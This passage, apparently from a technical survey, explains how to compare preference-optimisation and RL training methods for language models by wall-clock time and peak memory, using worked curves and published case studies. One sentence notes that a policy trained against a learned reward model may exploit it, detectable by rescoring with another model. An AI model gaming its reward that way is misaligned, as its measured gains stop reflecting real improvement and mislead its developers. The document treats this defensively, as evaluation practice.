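The zeroth-order method seems to save more than 42 GB compared with plain backpropagation, but it saves 5.7 GB compared with checkpointing. Averaging over ten directions improved accuracy, but evaluating them in parallel took more memory than backpropagation. Evaluating them one at a time would keep the peak at 6 GB but take longer.

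Panchal and colleagues describe the memory use of checkpointed backpropagation as comparable to that of the zeroth-order method, although it was nearly twice as high. Splitting the batch could probably have narrowed the gap. The zeroth-order run used 1.3 GB for activations and 4.7 GB for everything else. If backpropagation also needs about 4.7 GB for everything else, the batch accounts for the remaining 7 GB of its peak. Processing the 40 articles in five groups of eight, and adding up the gradients before updating, would cut those 7 GB to about 1.4 GB and the peak to about 6.1 GB. The gradient would be the same, though smaller groups might use the GPU less efficiently.

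The zeroth-order method used less memory but needed much more computation. It took about 8,700 iterations to settle at its final accuracy, compared with 1,500 for checkpointed backpropagation, and required 3.8 times as much arithmetic. The times are harder to compare, because Panchal and colleagues measure how long each method takes to reach its own stable accuracy. On one image task, the zeroth-order method settled at 77.6% accuracy after 840 minutes and backpropagation at 87.1% after 1,240 minutes, so the shorter time doesn't mean that the zeroth-order method learned faster.

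These results are less informative about training every weight. With such a small adapter, gradients and optimiser state take almost no memory, whereas in full training they take 14 of the 16 bytes per parameter, and checkpointing doesn't reduce them. A strong baseline for full training would therefore also need an optimiser that uses less memory. For example, storing Adam's two averages in one byte each would reduce the 16 bytes to 10.

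Using formulas for memory use, Katti and colleagues estimate that a zeroth-order method for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model saves a factor of about 2 over plain backpropagation at moderate text lengths and up to 25 at 32,768 tokens. With checkpointing, the saving at 32,768 tokens falls to a factor of about 5. These estimates assume that the code stores the attention scores between every pair of tokens, which many current implementations avoid. Leaving those scores out of the formulas gives factors of roughly 10 without checkpointing and 3 with it. The estimates also assume an optimiser that stores nothing between updates. With Adam, the saving on the trained network's own parameters would be a factor of 8.

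Another way to match memory is to use each method to train the largest model that fits. Katti and colleagues did this at an estimated 17 GB, again on a supervised reading task. They trained Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters using a zeroth-order method, and GPT2-medium, which has about 0.35 billion, using backpropagation. After two hours, accuracy was around 82% with the zeroth-order method and below 75% with backpropagation. This comparison is sensible for someone whose device can't be upgraded, but the baseline was weak because the 17 GB estimate for backpropagation was calculated without checkpointing. With checkpointing, the same formulas give about 15 GB for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The larger Llama models also probably answered more questions correctly before this training, so their final accuracy is poor evidence of how well zeroth-order updates work.

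Forward passes can still save some memory when backpropagation uses memory-saving techniques. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses forward passes to estimate which examples would be most useful for training a model. This is data selection, not training, but it involves the same choice between backpropagation and random directions. In the first stage, on a billion-parameter Llama model, peak memory was 2.96 GB with forward passes and 3.91 GB with backpropagation, a 24% saving. He and colleagues report that forward passes still had a clear advantage when backpropagation used both checkpointing and offloading. However, the first stage took about 14 times as long with forward passes (0.80 hours instead of 0.058).

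Papers can make comparisons easier by reporting results against backpropagation both with and without checkpointing, as *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* (2023) does for time and memory, though it doesn't concern language models. In a preference-optimisation study, it would also help to use the same adapter, reference model, response length and generation batch for both methods, so that these choices can't account for the difference.

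### Why memory works better as a limit

Dividing reward gain by time gives a reward rate, but dividing it by peak memory doesn't give a comparable measure, because a run uses up time but only occupies memory until it ends. Leaving memory free helps only if something else can use it.

Suppose two methods run for the same time. One gains 0.20 in reward and needs 20 GB, while the other gains 0.10 and needs 6 GB. The second gains more per gigabyte (0.017 against 0.010), but this ratio doesn't help to choose between them. Both fit on a 24 GB GPU, where the first is better because it gains more reward, and only the second can run on a 16 GB GPU. Similarly, ZOPrO's reported 12 GB, against about 18 GB for first-order training, matters a great deal on a 16 GB GPU but may not matter on a 24 GB one.

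Freed memory is useful when it saves time, for example by letting a GPU generate more responses at once. In the billion-parameter example, RLOO's networks leave 4 GB of a 24 GB GPU for the generation cache, enough for 29 responses at once. The zeroth-order method leaves 18 GB, enough for 134. To generate 512 responses, RLOO would need 18 rounds and the zeroth-order method would need 4. A round with more responses takes longer, but usually not proportionally longer, so the zeroth-order method would finish generating sooner.

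RLOO could recover most of that time by moving 12 GB of optimiser data off the GPU before generation. It would then have room for 119 responses and need five rounds, though the two transfers would take about a second. A fair comparison therefore uses the best settings for each method on the same GPU. Spare memory might allow a larger generation batch, or allow checkpointing to be switched off, which avoids recomputation. If each method is set up to use the whole GPU, its reward at a given time includes the benefit of its lower memory use.

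Reducing peak memory can also reduce the number of GPUs a run needs, but only by whole GPUs. If a PPO run needs 36 GB and the available GPUs have 24 GB each, the run needs at least two. It would still need two at 30 GB, but only one at 23 GB. Suppose the smaller version takes eight hours on one GPU and the original takes five hours on two. The smaller version uses 8 GPU-hours instead of 10 but takes three hours longer.

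Spare memory can also be used for larger groups of responses, though this helps only up to a point. Leng and colleagues trained the Olmo model on responses that a learned reward model had sorted into preferred and rejected. For most of their methods, average benchmark scores rose as groups grew from two responses to eight, then levelled off or dipped slightly at 16. For that model and data, freeing enough memory to go from eight responses to 16 would have brought little or no improvement.

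## Plotting and reading reward against time

A progress curve with time on the horizontal axis shows how much reward a method had gained at each point in its run. Take two made-up methods, A and B, whose reward gains after *t* hours are:

gain of A = 1.0 × (1 − e^(−t/10))

gain of B = 0.6 × (1 − e^(−t/2))

Method A can raise reward by 1.0 in total and takes 10 hours to reach 63% of that gain. Method B can raise reward by only 0.6 in total but reaches 63% of its gain in 2 hours.

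| Hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of A | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gain of B | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

B leads until about 9 hours, when A overtakes it. Real runs give us noisy scores at scattered times rather than formulas, so careless plotting can change where the curves appear to cross.

### Building the curve

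The trainer saves the policy's weights at intervals during the run and records the training time at each save. Checkpoints should be closer together at the start, where curves bend most. B makes half of its total gain in the first 1.4 hours, so hourly checkpoints would give only one point on the steepest part. Scoring a checkpoint requires only the weights, which take up about 2 GB per billion parameters, so there is usually enough storage for dozens of them.

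After training, the experimenter scores every checkpoint from every method on the same held-out prompts, with the same scorer, sampling temperature and length limit. For example, Khatri and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts every 100 steps. The reward logged during training is a poor substitute because the prompts change from batch to batch.

Saved checkpoints also make it possible to add another scorer later, which is useful when the policy was trained against a learned reward model. If the curve keeps rising under that model but falls under a different one, the policy has probably learned to exploit the first.

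The next step is to subtract the starting reward. Methods that start from the same policy should share one starting score, estimated from extra samples, because an error in it moves the whole curve up or down. With separate starting scores, noise alone could put one method ahead.

Checkpoints from different runs rarely fall at the same times, so comparing their curves requires a common time grid, such as every half hour. A straight line between neighbouring checkpoints estimates the value at each grid point. If B has checkpoints at 3.4 hours (a gain of 0.490) and 4.3 hours (0.530), the line gives 0.517 at 4 hours. The true value is 0.519, slightly higher because the curve flattens between the two checkpoints.

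Averaging over seeds comes last, and the average should end where the shortest run ends. Suppose three seeds of A have gained 0.55, 0.63 and 0.71 after 10 hours, and the run with the lowest gain then crashes. If the other two each gain only another 0.03 in the next hour, the average still jumps from 0.63 to 0.70. Extending the crashed run with a flat or rising line would replace missing data with a guess. It is better to stop the average at 10 hours and plot the other two runs separately after that.

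### What smoothing does

Many papers smooth their curves with a moving average. If each plotted point is the average of the previous hour, a steadily rising curve appears about half an hour late. After one hour, smoothing cuts B's plotted gain from 0.24 to 0.13 and A's from 0.10 to 0.05, so B's lead falls from 0.14 to 0.08. The delay also moves the point where the curves cross from 9.0 hours to 9.5, because A is still rising while B is nearly flat.

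Smoothing reward over a fixed number of steps can delay one method's curve more than another's when reward is plotted against time. Averaging over the previous 100 steps delays a curve by about 50 steps, which is 50 minutes if each step takes a minute but only 12.5 minutes if each takes 15 seconds. This makes the method with slower steps look worse than it is.

Centring the smoothing window on each point removes most of the delay, but the first point has no earlier points to include. Its plotted value averages the starting reward with later, higher ones, so the method seems to have improved before training began. Scoring each checkpoint on more prompts reduces noise without either distortion. A smoothed plot should also show the raw points and give the width of the window in minutes.

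### Fixed budget and fixed target

*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), a guide to benchmarking numerical optimisation algorithms, describes two ways to read such a plot. A *fixed-budget* reading compares the rewards that the methods have reached at a given time (a vertical cut through the plot), and a *fixed-target* reading compares the times they took to reach a given reward (a horizontal cut).

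With a budget of 4 hours, B gains 0.52 and A gains 0.33. B is the better choice for someone with four hours of GPU time, and A is better for someone with twelve. Methods can be compared this way at any time that all their runs reach, since each has some reward at every point in its run. B's gain at 4 hours is 1.6 times A's, but that doesn't show how much faster B is, because nobody knows how much harder it is to gain 0.52 than 0.33.

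Reading the reward at a fixed time budget also assumes that the run would have gone the same way if it had been planned to end then. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 12 hours, it is still at half its starting value after 6. A run planned for 6 hours would probably have reached a higher reward by that point.

At a fixed target of 0.5, B takes 3.6 hours and A takes 6.9, so B is 1.9 times as fast. Hansen and colleagues prefer this kind of reading because a ratio of times has a plain meaning. The ratio depends heavily on the target, though:

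| Target gain | A | B | A's time ÷ B's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 2.0 h | 0.7 h | 2.8 |
| 0.33 | 4.0 h | 1.6 h | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 6.9 h | 3.6 h | 1.9 |
| 0.55 | 8.0 h | 5.0 h | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 12.0 h | Never | None |

Someone who picked the target after seeing the curves could report almost any speed-up up to 3. One safeguard, described by Hansen and colleagues, is to take the targets from a reference method. The experimenter chooses time budgets in advance, say 2, 4 and 8 hours, and uses the rewards that the reference reaches at those times as the targets. With A as the reference, the targets are 0.18, 0.33 and 0.55.

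B never reaches 0.7. The formula makes this certain, but a real 12-hour run of B would show only that B needs more than 12 hours. Entering 12 hours in an average would make B look faster than it is, and leaving the run out would be worse. Hansen and colleagues count failed runs like this:

average time to target = total time spent in all runs ÷ number of runs that reached the target

The total counts a successful run only until it reaches the target. Suppose five seeds run for at most 12 hours, and three reach the target after 5, 6 and 7 hours. Dividing the total by the number of successes gives (5 + 6 + 7 + 12 + 12) ÷ 3 = 14 hours, while the successful runs alone average 6. The 14 hours is an estimate of the time needed to succeed if each failed run is followed by another with a new seed. It depends on the time limit, and an 8-hour limit would lower it to 11.3 hours. It is also very uncertain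 with few seeds. Hansen and colleagues point out that even 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none in 15.

Noise can make a method seem to reach a target that it never reaches. If a curve flattens at 0.48 and each evaluation has a standard error of 0.02, each evaluation has a 16% chance of exceeding a target of 0.50. The chance that at least one of ten evaluations exceeds it is about 82%. Requiring two checkpoints in a row above the target makes a false result much less likely.

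Hansen and colleagues measure time by counting evaluations of the function being optimised, because clock time depends on the machine and the code. The nearest equivalent here is to count scored responses, but that would hide differences in the time per response.

### Average and marginal reward rate

The reward rate defined earlier, gain divided by time, is the *average rate* over the run so far. The *marginal rate* is the slope of the curve at time t, or how much reward the next hour would add if the slope stayed the same. It is 0.1 × e^(−t/10) per hour for A and 0.3 × e^(−t/2) per hour for B.

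| Hours | Average rate of A | Average rate of B | Marginal rate of A | Marginal rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.190 | 0.082 | 0.110 |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.130 | 0.067 | 0.041 |
| 9 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| 12 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

Both rates fall as the curves flatten, so a method looks faster if its run stops earlier. Suppose one team trains A for 20 hours and another trains B for 12. A averages 0.043 reward per hour and B averages 0.050, so B looks faster. Yet A had gained more than B after 12 hours, and it finished 0.26 higher.

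If two runs last equally long, the one that gains more reward has the higher average rate, because both gains are divided by the same time. If two runs stop at the same reward, the shorter one has the higher rate. The rate therefore adds nothing to a fair comparison, made at equal time or equal reward, and is misleading in any other. A paper that reports a rate should state the time or reward at which it applies.

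The marginal rate helps in deciding whether to continue a run. After 4 hours, another hour of B adds about 0.03 to the reward, and after 9 hours it adds almost nothing. B's lead is largest, at 0.21, at 2.7 hours, when A's marginal rate overtakes B's and A starts to catch up.

This doesn't mean that one should switch from B to A at 2.7 hours, because A's slope at that time belongs to a policy that has gained only 0.24, while B's policy has already gained 0.45. At the same reward, B improves faster until both have gained 0.5. If A's rate depended only on the current reward, it would be best to run B for 3.6 hours and then change to A, which would reach 0.7 after 8.7 hours instead of 12. But two policies with the same reward can differ in other ways, so only a run that makes the switch could confirm the saving.

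### Which rates can be compared

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both methods' rates by ten, so their ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change either rate, because the constant cancels when one subtracts the starting reward. The ratio of the rates therefore doesn't depend on the reward's units, as long as both methods use the same scorer on the same prompts.

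Stretching the reward scale unevenly changes the ratio between the methods' gains. Squaring each gain on the curve, for example, would raise B's gain at 4 hours from 1.6 times A's to 2.5 times. Each method would still take the same time to reach a target, because the target would be rescaled too. These times are only sure to stay the same if the rescaling is applied to the finished curve. Squaring the rewards of individual responses before averaging them could reorder the methods, since it would favour a policy with a few excellent responses over one whose responses are consistently good.

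Rates from different reward models are not comparable, because the same gain in score may represent different amounts of improvement. If the checkpoints still exist, scoring them all with one model solves the problem. There is no similar fix for rates from different tasks. Raising accuracy from 40% to 50% on school mathematics in an hour isn't equivalent to raising it from 80% to 90% on coding in the same time. Ratios of times are easier to compare across tasks, because "half the time to reach the baseline's final reward" means the same thing for each task.

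### A\*-PO: the same runs by step and by time

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, plotted the same runs against steps and against time. Their method, A\*-PO, does part of its work before training starts. It starts from the same rearranged solution as DPO, in which, for every response,

β × log(policy's probability ÷ reference's probability) = reward − V\*

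where V\* is the term that depends only on the prompt. DPO cancels this term, whereas A\*-PO estimates it by sampling eight responses per prompt from the starting policy:

V\* ≈ β × log(average of e^(reward/β))

The estimate is 0.48 when β = 0.5, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and two of the eight answers are correct. Training then uses a much smaller β, generates only one response per prompt, and adjusts the policy to bring the two sides of the first equation closer together.

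Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with an answer checker, so the results don't involve learned preferences. They compared A\*-PO with PPO, GRPO and REBEL, an earlier method that fits the difference in reward between two responses. The table gives training time on four H100 GPUs and accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark:

| Model size | PPO | GRPO | REBEL | A\*-PO |
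|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 10.8 h, 57.0% | 15.0 h, 58.0% | 10.3 h, 57.8% | 6.9 h, 57.8% |
| 3B | 13.6 h, 65.8% | 18.3 h, 66.0% | 12.9 h, 67.0% | 8.8 h, 66.2% |
| 7B | 20.5 h, 74.4% | 20.2 h, 73.2% | 14.7 h, 74.6% | 11.0 h, 76.2% |

The four methods' training rewards rise in much the same way when plotted against steps (iterations over 256 prompts), but the curves separate when plotted against time because A\*-PO's steps are faster. GRPO generated two responses per prompt and made twice as many updates as A\*-PO, so A\*-PO improved about twice as much per update.

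On the time plot, A\*-PO's curve starts after zero hours because Brantley and colleagues include the time spent sampling eight responses per prompt. This produces 60,000 responses, about a quarter of all the responses A\*-PO generates. Starting the curve at zero would have hidden this work. Because of the late start, A\*-PO is behind every other method at first. If preparation took one hour and each later step took half as long as a rival's, A\*-PO would catch up after two hours, so the rival would be the better choice for a shorter run.

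The gap between A\*-PO and GRPO might be smaller with a stronger GRPO baseline. GRPO used only two responses per prompt. With rewards of 0 or 1, the two rewards tie at least half the time on average, and a tie gives GRPO no reward signal. The time plots also show reward on training prompts, but the benchmark scores suggest that the methods did end at similar levels, at least on the two smaller models. In a test with responses of up to 16,384 tokens, A\*-PO took 49 hours, PPO 88 and GRPO 90, and all three had average accuracy between 21.0% and 21.6%.

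The paper also reports that A\*-PO reduces peak memory by more than 30%, but this is compared with REBEL on the two smaller models. Compared with GRPO, A\*-PO saved less than 2%.

### DUET: speed-ups at different budgets

*DUET* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups from using GRPO's token budget more selectively. The method samples more responses for prompts whose responses vary more in their effect on the gradient, and fewer for prompts with long responses. A prompt with twice the variation gets twice as many responses, and one with responses four times as long gets half as many.

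DUET also stops a response soon after an answer appears, and it stops most responses that are longer than about 80% of recent ones and still have no answer. It lets a random 5% of these long responses continue to the end and gives them 20 times the weight, so the policy still learns from problems that need long solutions. The method relies on recognising a finished answer, so it would need changes to train on open-ended preferences.

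Their main experiments trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with an answer checker. At full budget, GRPO generates eight responses per prompt. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500:

| Budget | GRPO accuracy | DUET accuracy | Speed-up over full-budget GRPO | Speed-up over GRPO at the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 56.8% | 61.6% | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Half | 56.4% | 62.1% | 2.51 | 1.74 |
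| Quarter | 54.9% | 61.4% | 3.4 | 1.72 |

The speed-up over full-budget GRPO doubles as the budget shrinks, but the speed-up at equal budgets barely changes. Most of the increase comes from generating fewer responses, which makes GRPO faster too. Half-budget GRPO is about 1.4 times as fast as full-budget GRPO (2.51 / 1.74) and loses only 0.4 points.

These accuracies come from one seed and each run's best checkpoint. With three seeds and the final checkpoint, full-budget GRPO scored 58.4%, half-budget DUET 60.1% and full-budget DUET 61.9%. The speed-ups fell to 2.09 at half budget and 1.38 at full budget, each with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

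The speed-ups appear to compare how long each method takes to run the same 232 steps, not how long it takes to reach a given accuracy. Hu, Zhao and colleagues also report the three-seed average accuracy every 30 steps, which allows a rough estimate of the time to reach a given accuracy. The next table interpolates between those averages and converts steps to time using the three-seed speed-ups. One unit of time is the average length of a GRPO step.

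| Target accuracy | GRPO, full budget | DUET, half budget | DUET, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 81 steps, 81 units | 74 steps, 36 units | 46 steps, 34 units |
| 60% | Not reached in 232 steps | 116 steps, 56 units | 59 steps, 43 units |

Half-budget DUET has by far the larger speed-up, but full-budget DUET reaches both targets at least as soon because it improves more per step. The times are approximate because they are calculated as if every step of a run took equally long. DUET's early steps are slower than its later ones, so its true times to these targets are probably somewhat longer. The accuracies also vary between seeds by up to about three points, enough to change the order of the two DUET versions. All the methods levelled off by about step 120, so nearly half of the time counted in the reported speed-ups was spent on steps that brought little further improvement.

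### Summarising a curve in one number

The *area under the curve*, divided by the length of the run, is the average gain over the run. Over 12 hours it is 0.42 for A and 0.50 for B, although A finishes 0.10 higher. B has the higher average in any run shorter than about 18 hours, even though its gain is higher than A's only for about the first 9. The average equals the expected gain if training is interrupted at a random moment, with all moments equally likely. It suits someone on a shared cluster who may lose the GPUs without warning, but it is a poor guide for someone who will use only the final policy. Measuring the area on a logarithmic time axis would give the early hours even more weight.

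Time to target can be measured for several targets at once. Hansen and colleagues plot the share of targets that a method has reached by each time. If the targets are A's gains after 2, 4, 8 and 10 hours, B reaches a quarter of them by 0.7 hours, half by 1.6 and three quarters by 5.0, but does not reach the last. The plot shows both B's speed and its lower maximum gain. The plot's shape depends on the choice of targets, since adding easy ones would favour B.

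A fitted curve summarises a run by its ceiling and speed, and can predict rewards beyond the end of the run. For the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues use, a rearrangement makes the fit easier to inspect:

gain so far ÷ gain still to come = (C ÷ C_mid)^b

With logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with slope *b*. When several variants of their recipe had similar ceilings, Khatri and colleagues gave them all the average ceiling, refitted the curves and compared only the slopes. The slope was 2.01 with their preferred loss and 1.77 with DAPO's. If the ceiling isn't fixed, a slightly higher estimate of it can offset a lower estimate of the slope.

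A run that stops before its curve bends says very little about its ceiling. Compare A with an alternative:

gain = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−t/7.7))

Over the first three hours, the two methods' rewards differ by less than 0.003, far less than the noise in most evaluations. After 12 hours they are at 0.70 and 0.63, and their ceilings are 1.0 and 0.8. B's ceiling is much easier to estimate from a three-hour run because B has already made more than three quarters of its gain. Short runs are therefore most likely to give a wrong estimate for slow methods with high ceilings.

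*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the compute budget of most runs. It describes a simpler curve in which reward rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. A method that has gained 0.4 after 4 hours and 0.5 after 8 would then reach 0.6 after 16. This curve has no upper limit, so it must eventually overestimate any reward that has a maximum, such as accuracy.

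On average, both kinds of curve explained more than 99% of the variation in the data used to fit them, so a close fit can't show which is right. The curves' predictions were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues tested their curve over a similar range, predicting a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its first 50,000. All this evidence comes from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, mostly with checked answers. With a learned reward model, reward under an independent scorer may peak and then fall, which neither curve can describe.

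## Giving the baseline the same amount of time

There are four ways to give a baseline the same time budget as a new method, and they can disagree about which method is better. Take a new method and a slower baseline, each set up to make 1,000 updates while the learning rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero. The new method finishes in 4 hours and the baseline in 10. Suppose both follow a made-up formula:

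gain = ceiling × (1 − e^(−D/K)) × (1 − 0.3 × r)

Here r is the current learning rate as a share of its peak. D is the number of updates so far, weighted by learning rate, so an update at half the peak rate counts as half. The last factor represents noise. While the learning rate is high, each update also moves the policy in random directions, which reduces the gain by up to 30%.

The baseline has a ceiling of 0.60 and a K of 100. The new method has a ceiling of 0.58 and a K of 250, so it learns less from each update. After 1,000 updates the baseline has gained 0.60 and the new method 0.50, but the baseline has had six more hours. Matching the time gives these results:

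| Construction | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the baseline's curve at 4 hours | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Run the new method for 10 hours | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Rerun the baseline with its schedule fitted to 4 hours | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rescale the baseline's axis, with its step time a third too high | 0.50 | 0.44 |

**Cutting the baseline's curve** at the 4-hour mark needs no new run. At that point the baseline has made 400 updates and its learning rate is still at 60% of the peak. The result is useful to someone who may have to stop a long run early. It doesn't show that the new method is better for someone who has only 4 hours, because that person would plan a 4-hour run. A cut is more informative when the baseline wins anyway, since it wins despite an unfinished learning-rate schedule.

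**Extending the faster method** to 10 hours shows which method is better with that much time. The new method needs a fresh run of 2,500 updates, because the finished run's learning rate has reached zero. Continuing that run would leave its gain at 0.50, and the baseline would appear to lead by 0.10 instead of 0.02.

**Fitting the schedule** takes another four hours for each seed. It shows what each method can achieve in a run planned to last four hours, which is what most readers want to know. The result holds only for that budget.

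**Rescaling the axis** multiplies the number of updates by the time per update to give a time-adjusted curve. With the correct step time of 36 seconds, it gives the same 0.47 as cutting the curve. With an estimate of 48 seconds, it places the baseline at 300 updates instead of 400, which doubles the new method's lead. Rescaling is often the only option when a published curve has no times. The adjusted curve for ZOPrO is an example.

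### Why a run cut short is not a short run

The cut baseline and the fitted baseline both make 400 updates in four hours, but the fitted one gains 0.05 more. The fitted run learns less before the loss to noise is counted, because its learning rate falls sooner (D is 200 instead of 320). However, it ends with a learning rate of zero and loses nothing to noise, while the cut run loses 18%.

A fitted schedule can also do worse than cutting the run short. If the baseline had a K of 250, like the new method, it would gain 0.36 when cut short and 0.33 with a fitted schedule, because the learning rate would become small while the baseline still had much to learn. A higher peak learning rate might fix this. If retuning doesn't help, the stronger of the two results is the fairer baseline.

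With a constant learning rate, stopping a long run early is equivalent to planning a shorter run, as long as nothing else follows a schedule. The KL penalty weight and the response length limit sometimes follow one.

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) showed in *No Train No Gain* how much this can matter. They tested methods meant to speed up the pretraining of two small language models, BERT and T5, so their results involve neither preferences nor reinforcement learning. In several of the original papers, researchers had trained the baseline and the new method for the same number of iterations, then claimed a speed-up because the new method finished sooner with a similar result. At that point, the baseline's learning rate was still falling.

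Their remedy is to set the budget in hours, measure performance only at the end, and tie every schedule to the same clock. For a straight-line schedule this means:

learning rate = peak × (1 − time used ÷ time budget)

Earlier work on training BERT with small budgets had already used elapsed time in this way. Kaddour and colleagues added a correction for hardware, which they call *reference system time*:

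reference time = number of iterations × average time per iteration on a reference machine

"No Train No Gain" measured the average time per iteration over 1,000 iterations on a reference machine, with an Nvidia RTX 3090 for BERT and an A100 for T5. It counted every iteration as taking that average time, so the runs could take place on any machine in a shared cluster. When the policy generates its own training data, response lengths change during the run, so one would have to time several checkpoints on the reference machine instead of using a single average.

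The next table gives T5's scores on a set of written tasks, averaged over three seeds. Layer stacking starts with a shallow network and doubles its depth by copying its layers, so early iterations are fast. The Sophia optimiser does more computation per iteration.

| Budget | Baseline | Layer stacking | Sophia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 34.2 | 38.9 | 26.7 |
| 12 hours | 38.3 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| 24 hours | 39.5 | 38.9 | 34.1 |

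Layer stacking was clearly better than the baseline with a 6-hour budget and slightly worse with 24 hours. Kaddour and colleagues concluded that no method beat the baseline on downstream tasks across both models with a 24-hour budget.

*Stepsize anything* (2025) proposes a schedule for runs with a fixed number of iterations. Comparing methods by time with such a schedule means first working out how many iterations each can complete in the hours available.

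Training one shared run for several time budgets takes less compute than training a separate run for each. The shared run holds the learning rate constant and saves checkpoints. For each budget, a short final stretch starts from a checkpoint early enough to fit the budget and lowers the rate to zero. Separate runs of 2, 4 and 10 hours take 16 hours in total. If the final stretch is a fifth of each budget, a shared run of 8 hours plus stretches of 0.4, 0.8 and 2 hours takes 11.2 hours. Both preference-optimisation methods should use the same kind of schedule, since its shape can affect the result.

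### When the clock starts

*TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two different starting points in one study. For each prompt, the method samples one response at a low temperature, so the policy mostly picks its most likely tokens, and three at a higher temperature. It trains only on those three and uses the low-temperature response for comparison. For the first 20 steps, however, it samples every response at the higher temperature. Lin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with an answer checker, so this is not evidence about learned preferences.

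Against GRPO, they started the clock after those 20 steps and took each method's best score in the following 12 hours. The score is the sum of the model's accuracy on two competition exams, so it runs from 0 to 2. They also list the times from the start of training, which makes it possible to redo the comparison:

| Budget | TGRL | GRPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours after the warm-up | 1.083 | 1.035 | 0.048 |
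| 12 hours from the start | 1.060 | 1.035 | 0.025 |

TGRL reached 1.083 only after 13.8 hours of training. GRPO reached its best score after 11.4 hours, so it keeps that score under either time limit. The second row is based on the assumption that all of TGRL's figures come from one run, which seems likely from the step numbers.

Lin and colleagues argue that counting the warm-up would be unfair to TGRL, because both methods train identically during it. But if they do, both also need about the same time for it, so counting it puts neither at a disadvantage. Anyone who uses TGRL also has to run the warm-up. Even the larger lead is modest, since repeated evaluations of the finished models varied by roughly 0.04 to 0.05 on the combined score.

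The comparison with DAPO counts time from the start of training. After 12 hours, TGRL's best score was 1.060 and DAPO's was 0.952. TGRL took 36% less time to exceed 0.9045, which is 95% of DAPO's best score: 6.4 hours, compared with 10.0 for DAPO.

The saving is much less certain than it looks. The reported steps are all multiples of ten, so the evaluations were probably ten steps apart. A DAPO step took about 20 minutes, which puts the previous evaluation at about 6.7 hours. DAPO could have passed the target at any time after that, and TGRL at any time after about 4.8 hours. The true saving could therefore be anything from about 0.3 to 5.2 hours.

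*Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Su, Guan and colleagues, 2025) made a choice that favours the baseline. Its method, TRAPO (unrelated to the TraPO in the study of Range-GRPO), also trains on mathematics with an answer checker. When the policy does poorly on a problem, TRAPO gives it the beginning of a solution written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. TRAPO trains the policy to imitate that part and applies reinforcement learning to the part the policy writes itself.

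One rival does the same two things in sequence, with supervised fine-tuning on full solutions followed by reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues compared average training reward after equal time on eight GPUs, but started the rival's clock at its second stage:

| Hours | TRAPO | Two-stage rival, second stage only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.601 | 0.650 |
| 20 | 0.684 | 0.712 |
| 30 | 0.744 | 0.726 |
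| 40 | 0.722 | 0.710 |
| 50 | 0.768 | 0.732 |

The baseline's first stage took another 42 hours. If that time is counted, the baseline would have had only eight hours of reinforcement learning by the 50-hour mark, and its reward would probably have been below 0.65. TRAPO's lead at 50 hours would then be at least three times as large. Excluding the first stage is right only for someone who already has a suitable fine-tuned model.

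Cutting these curves is reasonable because the reinforcement learning used a constant learning rate. Fitting the whole two-stage baseline to a time budget is harder, since someone with 89 hours (TRAPO's total) might spend less than 42 of them on fine-tuning. Up to half of TRAPO's responses to a prompt can also begin with part of an expert solution, which makes a correct answer more likely. Su and colleagues leave those responses out of their plot of reward against steps, but if the table includes them, its rewards for TRAPO are too high.

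### Reconstructing a clock

Sometimes nobody has run the baseline on the hardware in question. Piché and colleagues report a twofold speed-up for their system, PipelineRL, but that figure depends partly on an estimate of how long a conventional loop would take on 128 GPUs.

PipelineRL trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 17,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 updates of 1,024 responses each. It used 128 GPUs, with 48 generating responses and 80 updating the policy. It sends new weights to the generating GPUs after every update, even in the middle of a response, so no GPU has to wait for the longest response to finish.

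For the conventional loop, they modified PipelineRL to collect enough responses for several updates, shuffle them, and then make the updates. This gave a real curve of reward against samples. They then estimated how fast an efficient conventional system would process those samples:

- For generation, they divided the responses needed for one cycle into eight batches, ran each batch on 16 GPUs, and took the longest time. This imitates eight groups of 16 GPUs working at once.
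- For updates, they measured the time on 16 GPUs and corrected it for the 128 that a conventional loop could use.

The baseline made 32 updates per cycle, the most that was stable (training diverged with 64). At that setting, each GPU had only 256 responses to generate and was partly idle once the short ones were finished. With 8 or 16 updates per cycle, the conventional loop improved the model as much per sample as PipelineRL did but processed samples more slowly.

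A separate calculation supports the explanation, but not the exact figure. Piché and colleagues modelled both systems on 128 GPUs, with the same limit on how stale the data could become. In the model, 44 GPUs that always have enough responses to work on generate almost as many tokens per second as 128 GPUs that run short of them. The remaining 84 can update the policy, which makes PipelineRL up to 1.57 times as fast. The twofold figure could still be right, because the experiment didn't hold staleness equal.

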